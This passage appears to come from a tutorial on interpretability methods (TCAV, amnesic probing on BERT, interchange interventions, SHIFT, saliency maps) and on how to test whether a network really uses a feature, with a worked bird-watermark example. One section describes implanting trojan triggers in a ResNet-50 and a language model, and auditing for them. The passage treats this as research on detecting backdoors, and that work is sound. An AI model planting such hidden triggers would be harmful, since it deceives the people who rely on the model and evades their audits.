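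In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. One class consisted of pictures with striped triangles of any colour. When colour and shape varied independently, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes in the data, "red" had a high score too, and its vector was closer to the vector for "triangle".

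The researchers consider the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that had striped triangles. Their explanation is plausible, but this accuracy doesn't establish it, because a network with the rule "striped, and either red or triangular" would also get all of those pictures right. Testing the network on striped red squares would distinguish that rule from "striped and triangular".

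Nicolson and colleagues also found that the result can depend on which layer is tested. In one network, the score for "cross" was high in one layer and low in the next, although decoders could read shapes accurately from both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave different results from the rest for 14% of the concept-class combinations. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether the vectors for related concepts are similar.

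In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) identify a statistical flaw in counting only the sign of S. Suppose the examples are well balanced, but chance differences between them tilt the logo's vector slightly, to (0.01, 1). S is then 0.02 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. If the vector had tilted the other way, the score would have been 0. More examples make the tilt smaller, but S still has a sign, so chance can still determine whether an unused feature scores 0 or 1.

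Averaging over many vectors brings the score back towards 0.5, but if examples are limited, each vector is fitted to fewer of them and is less precise. Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 1, an S of 0.02 counts as 0.51 of a vote instead of a whole one. This reduces the effect of noise, but it can't correct a vector that mixes logos with dogs.

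### Removing a direction

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, deletes a feature from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If v is a decoder's direction with length 1, the new activations are:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

A new decoder may still find the feature along other directions. The researchers therefore trained another decoder, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a linear decoder did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Each round removes about as many directions as the feature has possible values, so the total can reach hundreds. Removing that many could damage the model regardless of what they encoded, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was about 94% before any removal.

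| Feature of the word | Directions removed | Accuracy, random directions removed | Accuracy, feature's directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

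Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop of any feature, 87 points, but removing random directions as a control caused a drop of 82. BERT has only 768 activations for each word, so removing 738 directions leaves the model almost nothing to use. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses grammatical relations, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, much weaker than the evidence for parts of speech.

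To check whether they had also removed more than the intended feature, they gave the model the correct value of that feature and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to over 92% for every feature except grammatical relations, for which it reached only 74%, so removing grammatical relations had evidently removed other information too.

In the two-activation network, removing the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71) from a dog with a logo changes its activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and lowers its dog score from 2 to 0. This drop is not good evidence that the network uses the logo, because the same removal also lowers the score of a dog without a logo. That dog's activations change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and its score falls from 2 to 1.

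Removal can also miss a feature that the network uses, because it removes only what linear decoders can find. A later layer might still recover the feature by combining activations nonlinearly.

### Swapping values between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the chosen activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue to the output. The network produced each copied value itself, although it may never have produced the resulting combination of values.

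*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a small network that adds three inputs, i, j and k. Its three units compute i + j, i + j + k and k. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, they hold 9, 15 and 6. Copying the value of the first or third unit from the second run into the first run leaves the output at 6, while copying the value of the middle unit changes it to 15.

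Concluding from that last swap that k affects the output would be a false positive, because the middle unit also carries i and j. The second input should differ from the first only in k. With 1, 2 and 6, the middle unit holds 9, and copying it changes the output from 6 to 9, an increase of 3, which equals the difference in k. The equivalent test in a network that names animals uses two copies of one dog photograph, one with the dog's logo and one with the horse's, and swaps the activations thought to encode the logo. If the network uses those activations, its answer should move from "dog" towards "horse". As a control, swapping between two pictures that both have the dog's logo should change little.

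However, using matched pictures doesn't correct a badly chosen direction. In the two-activation network, a picture of a dog with a logo has activations (1, 1), and the same picture without the logo has (1, 0). If the first picture's value along the mixed direction is replaced with the second's, its activations become (0.5, 0.5) and its dog score falls from 2 to 1. Replacing only a₂ gives (1, 0) and leaves the score at 2, which is the right result for a network that ignores the logo.

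### When the removed feature has the wrong name

Even when removal changes a model's behaviour as intended, the experimenter can be wrong about what they removed. Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT in 2024 to stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted feature. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a language model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active for any given text. A person inspects the components that most affect the classifier and judges which are irrelevant to its task, and the experimenter switches those off.

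Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier trained to tell nurses from professors using a small language model's activations on their biographies. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier was only 63% accurate on biographies where gender did not predict profession. After SHIFT and some further training, it reached 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data, so SHIFT seemed to have found and removed the model's representation of gender.

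In 2025, other researchers found a simpler explanation. Switching off all 55 chosen components, without further training, gave 88.5% accuracy. Switching off only ten of them gave 85.6%. Those ten came from the very start of the model, before it combines each word with its neighbours, so they can respond only to single words or parts of words. The researchers then deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies instead of switching off components. A classifier trained on the edited biographies reached 86.5% when it read the same layer as the original, and 93.7% when it read an earlier one.

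The original classifier relied on information about gender, and SHIFT reduced that reliance. Concluding that the components represented gender in general would be a false positive, because components for words such as "she" and "his" would have been enough to produce this result. Switching off only the other 45 components also raised accuracy, to 84%, but they may have been responding to the same words. A better test would use biographies that reveal gender only indirectly, for example by mentioning that someone is a mother. The 2025 researchers conclude that this task is too simple to show whether SHIFT works.

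Researchers could make the same mistake with an injected logo. A direction labelled "horse logo" may encode only the colour green, and removing the direction would lower accuracy whether it encodes the logo or just the colour.

### Controls for tests inside the network

Four controls catch most of these errors:

- An untrained copy of the network shows how much a decoder can read without any learning by the network. Islam and colleagues trained decoders to mark which pixels belonged to an object and scored how well the marked area overlapped the real one. A one-layer decoder scored 70.6% on a trained ResNet-50 and 48.0% on an untrained one. A three-layer decoder scored 79.8% and 58.0%, so a more powerful decoder can raise the score without the network encoding anything more.
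- Random directions, equal in number to the feature's, show how much damage any removal does. They should also account for about as much of the variation in the activations, since deleting a direction along which the activations barely vary does little harm. Islam and colleagues made a similar comparison when they removed units and measured how well a decoder could label each pixel with its object's category. Removing the 300 units most related to shape lowered the score by 12.9 points, but removing 300 related to neither shape nor texture lowered it by 10.9.
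- A decoder for an irrelevant feature, such as a badge placed on random pictures, shows what the method reports for something that can't help predict the label. If removing the badge's direction costs as much accuracy as removing the logo's, the loss is not evidence that the network uses the logo. Chandhok and colleagues used a related control, training decoders on shuffled labels to check that they couldn't simply learn any labels they were given.
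- Tests on the input show whether the feature itself affects the output. The experimenter changes the logo in the picture and compares the result with that of changing its supposed direction inside the network.

When the two tests disagree, we should trust the input test, because a network uses a feature only if changing that feature changes its output. Suppose removing the logo's direction changes 25% of the answers, but replacing the logo in the pictures changes only 1%, no more than a control edit does. Then the direction encodes something else that the network uses. If instead replacing the logo changes 25% of the answers and removing the direction changes 1%, the network uses the logo but doesn't rely on the direction that the experimenter removed.

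## What saliency maps can and cannot show about feature use

All the tests described so far require the experimenter to choose a feature first. Someone who doesn't suspect the timestamp won't remove it from an X-ray or look for its direction in the activations. Saliency maps seem to solve this problem because they score every pixel without needing a feature to be named in advance.

### How three methods compute a map

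A gradient map scores each pixel by how quickly the network's score for its chosen label, h, changes as the pixel changes:

s_i = Σ_c |∂h/∂x_(i,c)|

Here x_(i,c) is the value of pixel i in colour channel c. The map therefore describes the effect of very small changes.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of grids, each showing where one pattern appears. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of h with respect to its activations, adds up the weighted grids, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a standard ResNet, a picture 224 pixels wide produces grids of only 7 by 7 cells, so the map is blurry.

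SHAP estimates each pixel's Shapley value. An exact calculation would have to cover every order of adding the pixels, which is impractical, so one common version compares the picture x with many background pictures b. It averages the following quantity over those pictures and over points on the straight line between b and x:

(x_i − b_i) · ∂h/∂x_i

Saliency methods can give different results for the same network even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a network's cancer score is min(1, t + u), where t is 1 if there is a timestamp and u is 1 if there is a tumour. On an X-ray with both, t + u is 2, so a small change to either doesn't affect the score, and both gradients are zero. But if the baseline is an X-ray with neither, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5.

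Zhou and colleagues point out that each method describes a mathematical property of the network, and that calling this property "importance" requires separate justification. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score doesn't establish that a feature matters to the prediction.

### The circular argument

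Medical researchers often check whether a diagnostic network's saliency maps highlight artifacts such as timestamps, relying on the maps to show what the network uses. Much of the evidence that maps can show this comes from networks trained with injected features, where experimenters count a map as correct if it highlights the injected feature. This assumes that the network uses the feature, and if the experimenters believe that because the maps highlight it, the argument is circular.

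A saliency map that misses an injected watermark may be right, since the network may not use the watermark. A map that highlights it may still be wrong, because the method might highlight any conspicuous mark. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the method highlights the watermark for networks that use it than for those that don't. Suppose it does so for 90% of networks that use the watermark and 80% of those that don't. Someone who thought use and non-use equally likely should then raise their estimate of use from 50% to only 53% after seeing the watermark highlighted. If the method highlighted it for only 10% of networks that don't use it, they should raise their estimate to 90%.

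To estimate these two rates, an experimenter needs networks whose use of the watermark they have established without the maps.

### Networks that had to use the injected change

Zhou and colleagues created such networks by reassigning the photographs' labels so that the bird in each one gave no information about the new label. A network with over 95% accuracy therefore had to rely on the injected change. They then measured the share of each map's total score, ignoring signs, that fell in the area the change could affect. A perfect map should have nearly all of its score there, however small the area, while a random map would have 40% of its score in an area covering 40% of the picture.

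One study tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. It used five kinds of injected change, ranging from blurred edges to watermarks. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of a picture. LIME divides the picture into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs.

No method consistently put close to 100% of its total score inside the changed area. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the change covered 40% of the picture. The average pixel inside the area therefore scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside it, but almost a third of the total score fell on pixels that could not have helped predict the label. Performance also depended strongly on the type of change, so a method that works for watermarks may not work for blurring.

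The maps often did better when the watermark was present than when its absence was the clue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detected the watermark when it was there and otherwise gave the negative answer by default. A doctor shown a map for a "healthy" answer could then see highlighted lung tissue even though the network gave that answer because a timestamp was missing.

However, some of the saliency outside the area may be accurate. Suppose a watermark moves a network's score by 10 points and the bird moves it by 2. The watermark always determines the answer, but a correct map should still assign the bird 2/12, or 17%, of the total saliency. Replacing the birds and measuring the change in the network's score would show how much of the saliency outside the area reflects their real effect.

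Zhou and colleagues found similar problems in text networks that had to rely on the words "a" and "the". They examined attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words in a text. Over 11 training runs, these articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, not much more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Networks that didn't need the watermark

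*Feature salience* also measured how often saliency maps highlight a watermark that the network has no reason to use. It trained some networks on pictures with the watermark mostly on dogs, some on pictures with it on half of each class, and the rest on pictures without it. The table shows the percent chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, where guessing would give 50.

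| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first group lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so those networks relied on it. The second group's results hardly changed. Yet for both groups, all five saliency methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average score of the whole picture. The difference in training accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in that measure. An edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

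The watermark scored highest in networks that had never seen one in training. That score may be correct, because those networks did worse when most of the dogs had watermarks, so the unfamiliar mark must have changed some of their outputs. The first two groups give a cleaner comparison.

The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but SHAP now gave the watermarked area a lower score with the watermark than without it. This version of SHAP had done best in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so some of its success with watermarks may have come from the watermarks' brightness. In those tests, SHAP's score for the watermark also rose with the size of the lettering.

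Appearance can't fully explain the scores, though, because SHAP's score for the watermark fell when Zhou and colleagues made the birds more predictive of the label and left the watermark the same. The score should fall if the networks relied on the watermark less. The *Feature salience* experiments used one standard type of convolutional network, left the saliency methods at their default settings, and ignored the signs of the scores. Signed maps might have separated the groups better, since only the first group had learned to treat the watermark as evidence for "dog".

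### What people conclude from the maps

Even an accurate map is useful only if people can interpret it. In the experiment with captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, 50 people judged saliency maps of the networks. Each person saw maps from two methods for all three classes, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on a scale of 1 to 10. People correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

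The answer key was only approximate for the network trained with perfect captions. That network might have used both the captions and the photographs, so people who rated the caption as highly important were not necessarily wrong. The study's other network was trained with random captions, which could not help it predict the label. Even for this network, people who looked at the saliency maps of cab images saw no clear difference in importance between the photograph and the caption.

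### Building the network by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights themselves, so they don't have to find out what it learned. Each picture contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. It does this by detecting each colour and counting the pixels of that colour.

The colour detector is made of ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The first step checks whether a value x is greater than i:

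G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Two such checks can identify a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

For N = 127, an input of 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 128 passes both checks and gives 1 − 1 = 0, while 126 passes neither and gives 0. To detect an orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, the network combines three of these units:

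C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_255(r) + I_127(g) + I_0(b) − 2)

C is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match, and 0 if only two match. Later layers add up C over the whole picture to give the score for orange.

Every orange pixel adds 1 to that score, so the correct map is known. Pixels of the winning colour count equally in favour of the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues measured each method's precision, the share of the map's attribution that falls on the right pixels, and its recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. A method failed if the harmonic mean of the two was below 0.5.

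| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP | Passes if signs don't count, but fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on the program that divides the picture into segments |
| Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank picture and the real one | Passes if the blank picture has the true background colour, but fails if it is black |
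| Occlusion, which covers one small area at a time and measures the change in score | Passes with the true background colour, but fails with black |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for positive pixels, judged against a blurred answer key, but cannot show negative ones |

The failures with black are striking because the true background, at 20 in each channel, looks almost black. Zhang and colleagues had made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, so replacing a pixel with black changed the output for reasons unrelated to the original pixel.

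The same effect undermines another common way to judge maps, adding or deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the output changes. The ranking of methods by adding pixels had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct ranking when the unpredictable responses were switched off, and 0.02 when they were switched on.

Hand-set networks may not resemble trained ones. This detector responds to a green value of 127 but not to 126 or 128, and a trained network would probably respond much more gradually. Zhang and colleagues accept that the resemblance is incomplete, but they argue that developers present these methods as general tools, so failure on even one simple network is informative, though a pass proves little. Such a failure is a good argument against the claim that a method works on any network, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on trained ones.

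*XAI-Units* gives some evidence on this because it pairs hand-built networks with networks trained on the same tasks, which mostly use tabular data. In the "conflicting" task, one feature can cancel another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In the "interacting" task, one feature changes another's weight. The table shows each method's mean squared error, so lower is better.

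| Method | Conflicting, hand-built | Conflicting, trained | Interacting, hand-built | Interacting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME, linear version | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

For the last three methods, the hand-built networks gave a fair estimate of the error on trained networks. For Integrated Gradients, they overstated the error on one task and understated it on the other. The researchers suggest that cancellation pushes the gradients in the hand-built network to zero, while a trained network spreads the calculation over many units. But the errors for the trained networks were measured as if those networks had learned the intended rule exactly. They learned it only approximately, so some of the error may come from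 the network rather than the saliency method.

The hand-built networks also exposed a software fault in a widely used version of the DeepLIFT method, which had an average error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had none. When the researchers applied one step of its calculation in the right place, the error fell to zero. The fault would have been harder to trace with confidence in a network whose workings were unknown.

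*XAI-Units* also includes an image test in which convolutional networks identify shapes on textured backgrounds. About 95% of the maps' score fell inside the shape when every background appeared equally often with every shape, but only about half did when certain backgrounds usually appeared with certain shapes. The researchers conclude that the networks in the second case relied on the background. That is plausible, but their evidence is those networks' higher accuracy and the maps themselves. Changing the backgrounds in the test pictures would give independent evidence.

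### Implanting triggers and asking people to find them

A third way to ensure that a network uses a feature is to implant a trojan, a hidden rule that makes the network give a wrong answer when a trigger is present. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were patches, which are small pasted pictures such as a green star. Four were styles that covered the whole picture, and four were objects, such as forks, that already appeared in some photographs. They relabelled a small number of training pictures containing each trigger, about one in 3,000 for the patches and styles, and trained the network further.

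They did not assume that this had worked. They tested the triggers on pictures from outside the training set and counted how often the network gave the planned wrong answer:

| Type of trigger | Share of pictures given the planned wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Patches | 92% to 98% |
| Styles | 82% to 100% |
| Objects | 31% to 43% |

The network called every picture repainted with elephant skin "ice cream". Objects changed its labels less reliably, and it called only 31% of pictures containing a fork "cicada". That is still strong evidence that the network had learned to associate forks with cicadas, since an ordinary network would rarely call a picture of a fork a cicada.

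The researchers then tested 16 saliency methods on pictures with patches, comparing each map with the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Plain gradient maps, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The test was easier than real use may be, because an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have any pictures that contain the trigger.

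Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that need no such pictures. These methods generate or search for images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the images will resemble the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the results and picked the trigger from eight options. They chose correctly 47% of the time with the best method and 49% with all nine together, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

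A follow-up competition set a new record on this test (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Two of the five entries also identified all four of the network's secret object triggers. For one of them, Angus Nicolson looked for concepts that affected the altered network but not an ordinary ImageNet network, a comparison that isn't always possible in practice. The style triggers remained very hard to find.

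Textures are a particular problem for saliency maps, which show only where something is. If elephant skin covers a whole picture, the map has no particular location to highlight. A map that highlights a cat also can't show whether the network used the cat's outline or its fur, since both are in the same place.

More recent work hasn't removed these limits. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used datasets built from known logical rules and found that every saliency method they analysed missed necessary information in some cases. Competitions to find implanted triggers have also covered other models, including forecasting models in a European Space Agency competition that Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found directions in the activations that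 correspond to implanted triggers, and tested these directions by using them to remove the triggers' effect. The researchers had to know the trigger in advance, so the method can't yet find unknown triggers, only confirm suspected ones.

### Using a map to decide what to test

A saliency map can suggest a feature to test. If maps of the animal network keep highlighting one corner, an experimenter who looks there might find a photographer's signature that was missing from the list of alternative features. They can then cover the signature, move it to images of other animals, and make a control edit of the same size elsewhere. If the network's answers change much more than they do with the control edit, the network uses the signature. The edits provide the evidence for this, and it would be just as good if the experimenter had noticed the signature by chance.

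A saliency map shows only where the network is sensitive, so the experimenter still has to work out which property of the highlighted area matters. If the map highlights a green star, for example, the experimenter has to test its colour, shape and position separately. Maps also often miss features that networks use, especially when the feature is the absence of something, so an area left blank may still matter.

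Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their saliency method on a network that must use a known feature, such as a mark added to the images. The results in *Feature salience* are a good reason to also test a second network, trained with the same mark placed at random. If the maps highlight the mark equally strongly in both networks, highlighting it in a third is almost no evidence that the third network uses it.

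Occlusion, a simple removal test, did best in Casper and colleagues' saliency test. *XAI-Units* reports a similar result for a language model trained to give a fixed response to a trigger word. Deleting one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00 for identifying the trigger, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.04. These methods share the weaknesses of other removal tests, so an experimenter who uses them to find features the model may use should repeat the important edits with a better replacement and a matched control.

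## A worked example: a watermark added to bird photographs

The following example applies these tests to a single case. Its numbers are invented, except where a named study supplies them.

An experimenter trains Network 1 on the true labels to tell apart two similar species of bird, A and B. Every training photograph of species B has a small watermark in the lower left corner, and no training photograph of species A has one. The test set contains 500 new photographs of each species, marked in the same way. Network 1 gets 495 right for each species, or 99%.

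The experimenter also trains a placebo network on the same photographs, with the watermark on a random half of each species' images. This network scores 94%.

### Why 99% suggests reliance on the watermark

Network 1 makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 pictures, while the placebo network makes 60. The watermark predicts the species perfectly, so it is the obvious explanation for the difference. A reader could easily conclude from this that network 1 tells the birds apart by the watermark.

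But a network could score just as well by recognising most of the birds and using the watermark only when it is unsure. Network 1 may also not use the watermark and may just have had a better training run, though five points would be a large difference. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds averaged 94.42% accuracy, and that some pairs of runs differed by more than one point.

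Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a real case in which two classifiers with similar scores used different rules. In a widely used photograph collection, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark near the bottom. The classifiers' average precision for horses was 80.45% and 81.60%. The one with the lower score, an older type that isn't a neural network, no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the watermark, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car when they added one. Removing the watermark had virtually no effect on the other classifier, a neural network. The researchers showed this on individual pictures and did not report how often it happened. The two classifiers had also learned from different editions of the collection, which may explain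 part of the difference.

### When the bird and the watermark disagree

To find out what network 1 does, the experimenter removes the watermark from the species B test pictures and adds it to the species A ones. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 500:

| | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 495 | 415 |
| Species B | 435 | 495 |

The bird and the watermark indicate different species in pictures of species A with a watermark and species B without one. For those pictures, 415 + 435 = 850 of Network 1's 1,000 answers match the bird. A network that used only the watermark would have got nearly all of them wrong. Network 1 uses the watermark, but it doesn't need it to classify most pictures correctly.

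The table also gives a range for how many answers depend on the watermark. For species B, removing it lowers the number of correct answers by 60, so at least 60 answers change. At most 70 can change, because if all 5 wrong answers became right, 65 right answers would have to become wrong to produce the same drop. For species A, the same reasoning gives between 80 and 90. Changing the watermark therefore changes the answer for 14% to 16% of the pictures.

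This small share is enough to explain the 99%. Suppose network 1 recognises the bird clearly in 850 pictures and is unsure enough about 140 others that the watermark determines its answer. It then gets 990 right when the watermark agrees with the bird and 850 right when it doesn't. A network with no useful watermark might get half of the 140 right, for a total of 920, close to the placebo network's 940.

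The effect is too large to be plausibly due to chance. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading cues in text classifiers, uses a statistical test for a difference between two proportions. It compares how often a classifier gives the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but that label is wrong with how often it gives that label when the cue is absent. For species A, network 1 answers "B" for 85 of 500 pictures with the watermark and 5 of 500 without it. The same test gives a z-score of 8.8, and anything above about 1.6 is significant at the 5% level.

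A watermark can do a lot of harm even if it plays only a minor role in a network's answers. On new photographs, which have no watermarks, network 1 will misclassify 13% of species B birds. The placebo network would probably have been the better choice, although it scored five points lower on the original test.

Real networks' reliance on added marks ranges from weak to strong. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks to photographs from nine classes, varying the font, size and position. They then tested the network with watermarks from the wrong classes and concluded that it relied only weakly on the watermarks and much more on the backgrounds. Varying the watermarks may have made them harder to learn than a fixed mark.

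In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks relied strongly on a line of three pixels in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. The line was red for one class and blue for the other, and only 30% of the training pictures had it. Accuracy was very high when the line's colour matched the class and low when the researchers swapped the colours.

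The same mark can also affect one network and not another. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that DINOv2 lost no accuracy from text watermarks that substantially lowered other networks' accuracy.

### Why removing the watermark is a conflict test here

Network 1 keeps 88% of its accuracy on unmarked species B birds (435 out of 495), but this result comes from a conflict test, not a removal test. Only species B had watermarks in training, so a missing watermark is evidence for species A.

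Pooling the two species hides this. When no test picture has a watermark, network 1 gets 495 + 435 = 930 pictures right, so its accuracy seems to fall by only six points. The species A pictures had no watermarks to begin with, so the whole loss is on species B.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a real experiment in which researchers put a red square on the training pictures of sheep but not on those of cows. On test pictures without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. A saliency map of such a mistake couldn't highlight the square, because the test picture didn't contain it.

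Tao and Shokri (2025) marked both classes in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. They used photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, which look almost the same except for the size of their beaks. They added a green square to the photographs of one species and a red square to those of the other, then tested the networks on clean photographs. A missing square doesn't favour either species, but a picture without one is still unfamiliar to the network. Dagaev and colleagues avoided this unfamiliarity too, since most of their training pictures had no line.

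### A second network that has to use the watermark

The experimenter trains network 2, which has the same design as network 1, on the same photographs after label reassignment with r = 0.5. Every photograph whose new label is B has the watermark. Network 2 gives the new label for 970 of 1,000 test pictures prepared in the same way.

By the bound for label reassignment, the watermark decides the answer for at least (0.97 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 94% of the pictures.

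This figure doesn't apply to network 1, which could reach a high accuracy by recognising the birds because they did predict the labels it learned from. Network 1's figure has to come from editing its own test pictures, and it is 14% to 16%.

Network 2 learned to use the watermark, so a network of this design can detect it. Network 1 must therefore have relied more on the birds for some reason other than the watermark being too small or faint to detect.

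### Further checks on network 1

The experimenter makes three more kinds of test picture. The plain backgrounds are 200 photographs of sky, water and leaves with no birds.

| Test pictures | Network 1's answers |
|---|---|
| Species A, grey patch where the watermark would be | 490 of 500 correct |
| Species B, grey patch in place of the watermark | 438 of 500 correct |
| Plain backgrounds, no watermark | "B" for 60 of 200 |
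| Plain backgrounds, with watermark | "B" for 184 of 200 |
| Species A, watermark in the upper right corner | 455 of 500 correct |

The grey patch covers the same area as the watermark. On species A, it reduces the number of correct answers by 5, compared with 80 for the watermark, so covering part of the picture explains little of the effect. On species B, network 1 does hardly better with the patch than with no watermark, so it isn't just responding to any object in that corner.

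The experimenter should repeat these edits on the placebo network, whose answers should hardly change. This check matters most if the networks started from ImageNet weights, because ImageNet contains watermarked photographs. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) found that Chinese-character watermarks affect ImageNet classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", as well as "carton", which was already known to be affected. A network that started from these weights may therefore respond to watermarks before the experimenter has added any.

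On plain backgrounds, the watermark raises the share of "B" answers from 30% to 92%, so it has a strong effect when there is no bird. The test without the watermark is essential because the network must choose one of two answers even for an empty sky. If it had also chosen "B" for 92% of the unmarked backgrounds, the result would not have been evidence that the watermark had any effect. Testing the watermark alone also helps to calibrate the conflict test.

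Moving the watermark to the upper right corner reduces its effect on species A from 80 lost answers to 40. Network 1 still responds to the mark outside its usual place, but less strongly, so "the network uses the watermark" is an incomplete description. During training, Zhou and colleagues used a watermark of "IMG" followed by four random digits, placed at random within a set region, so their networks could not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

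### Ten training runs

All the results so far come from one copy of network 1. The experimenter trains nine more, changing only the random seed. All ten score between 98.7% and 99.2% on the ordinary test, but in the conflict test the share of answers that follow the bird varies much more:

71%, 78%, 82%, 84%, 85%, 87%, 88%, 90%, 91%, 93%

The mean is 85% and the standard deviation is 6.6 points. With 1,000 test pictures, random variation in which pictures are in the test set would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points, so the networks differ in how much they use the watermark. An experimenter who had trained only the first network in this list would have reported reliance on the watermark in 29% of answers, about twice the 15% for the original network.

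Differences of this kind occur in real experiments. Dagaev and colleagues trained ten networks on coloured digits. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.9% on coloured test digits, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 38.4% on ordinary digits, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and found that the networks' performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

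Small datasets can make the problem worse. When Tao and Shokri trained ten networks on 60 photographs of buntings and grosbeaks, with no coloured squares added, pairs of networks gave the same answer for only 58% of the test pictures on average. Random guessing would produce agreement on about half.

Repeated runs matter for explanations too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' text experiments, the first network put nearly all its attention on the words that predicted the label. But over 11 runs, those words received an average of only 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

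The placebo network also needs ten runs, because the five-point gap is between two kinds of training. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

### Which conclusion fits which results

Network 1 could label the species correctly without using the bird. If species B usually appears over water, the network could be using the water, and none of the tests so far would reveal this because they all leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. To check, the experimenter takes the 495 marked photographs of species B that network 1 labelled correctly and makes three versions of each: one without the watermark, one with a species A bird pasted over the original bird but the same background and watermark, and one with both changes. As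 a control, the experimenter also pastes in other species B birds to check that pasting alone doesn't change the answers.

Every picture in the table originally got the answer "B". The middle columns give the answer after each change.

| Pattern | Watermark removed | Bird replaced | Both | What the experimenter can say about these pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | A | B | A | "The watermark decided the answer, and the species made no difference." |
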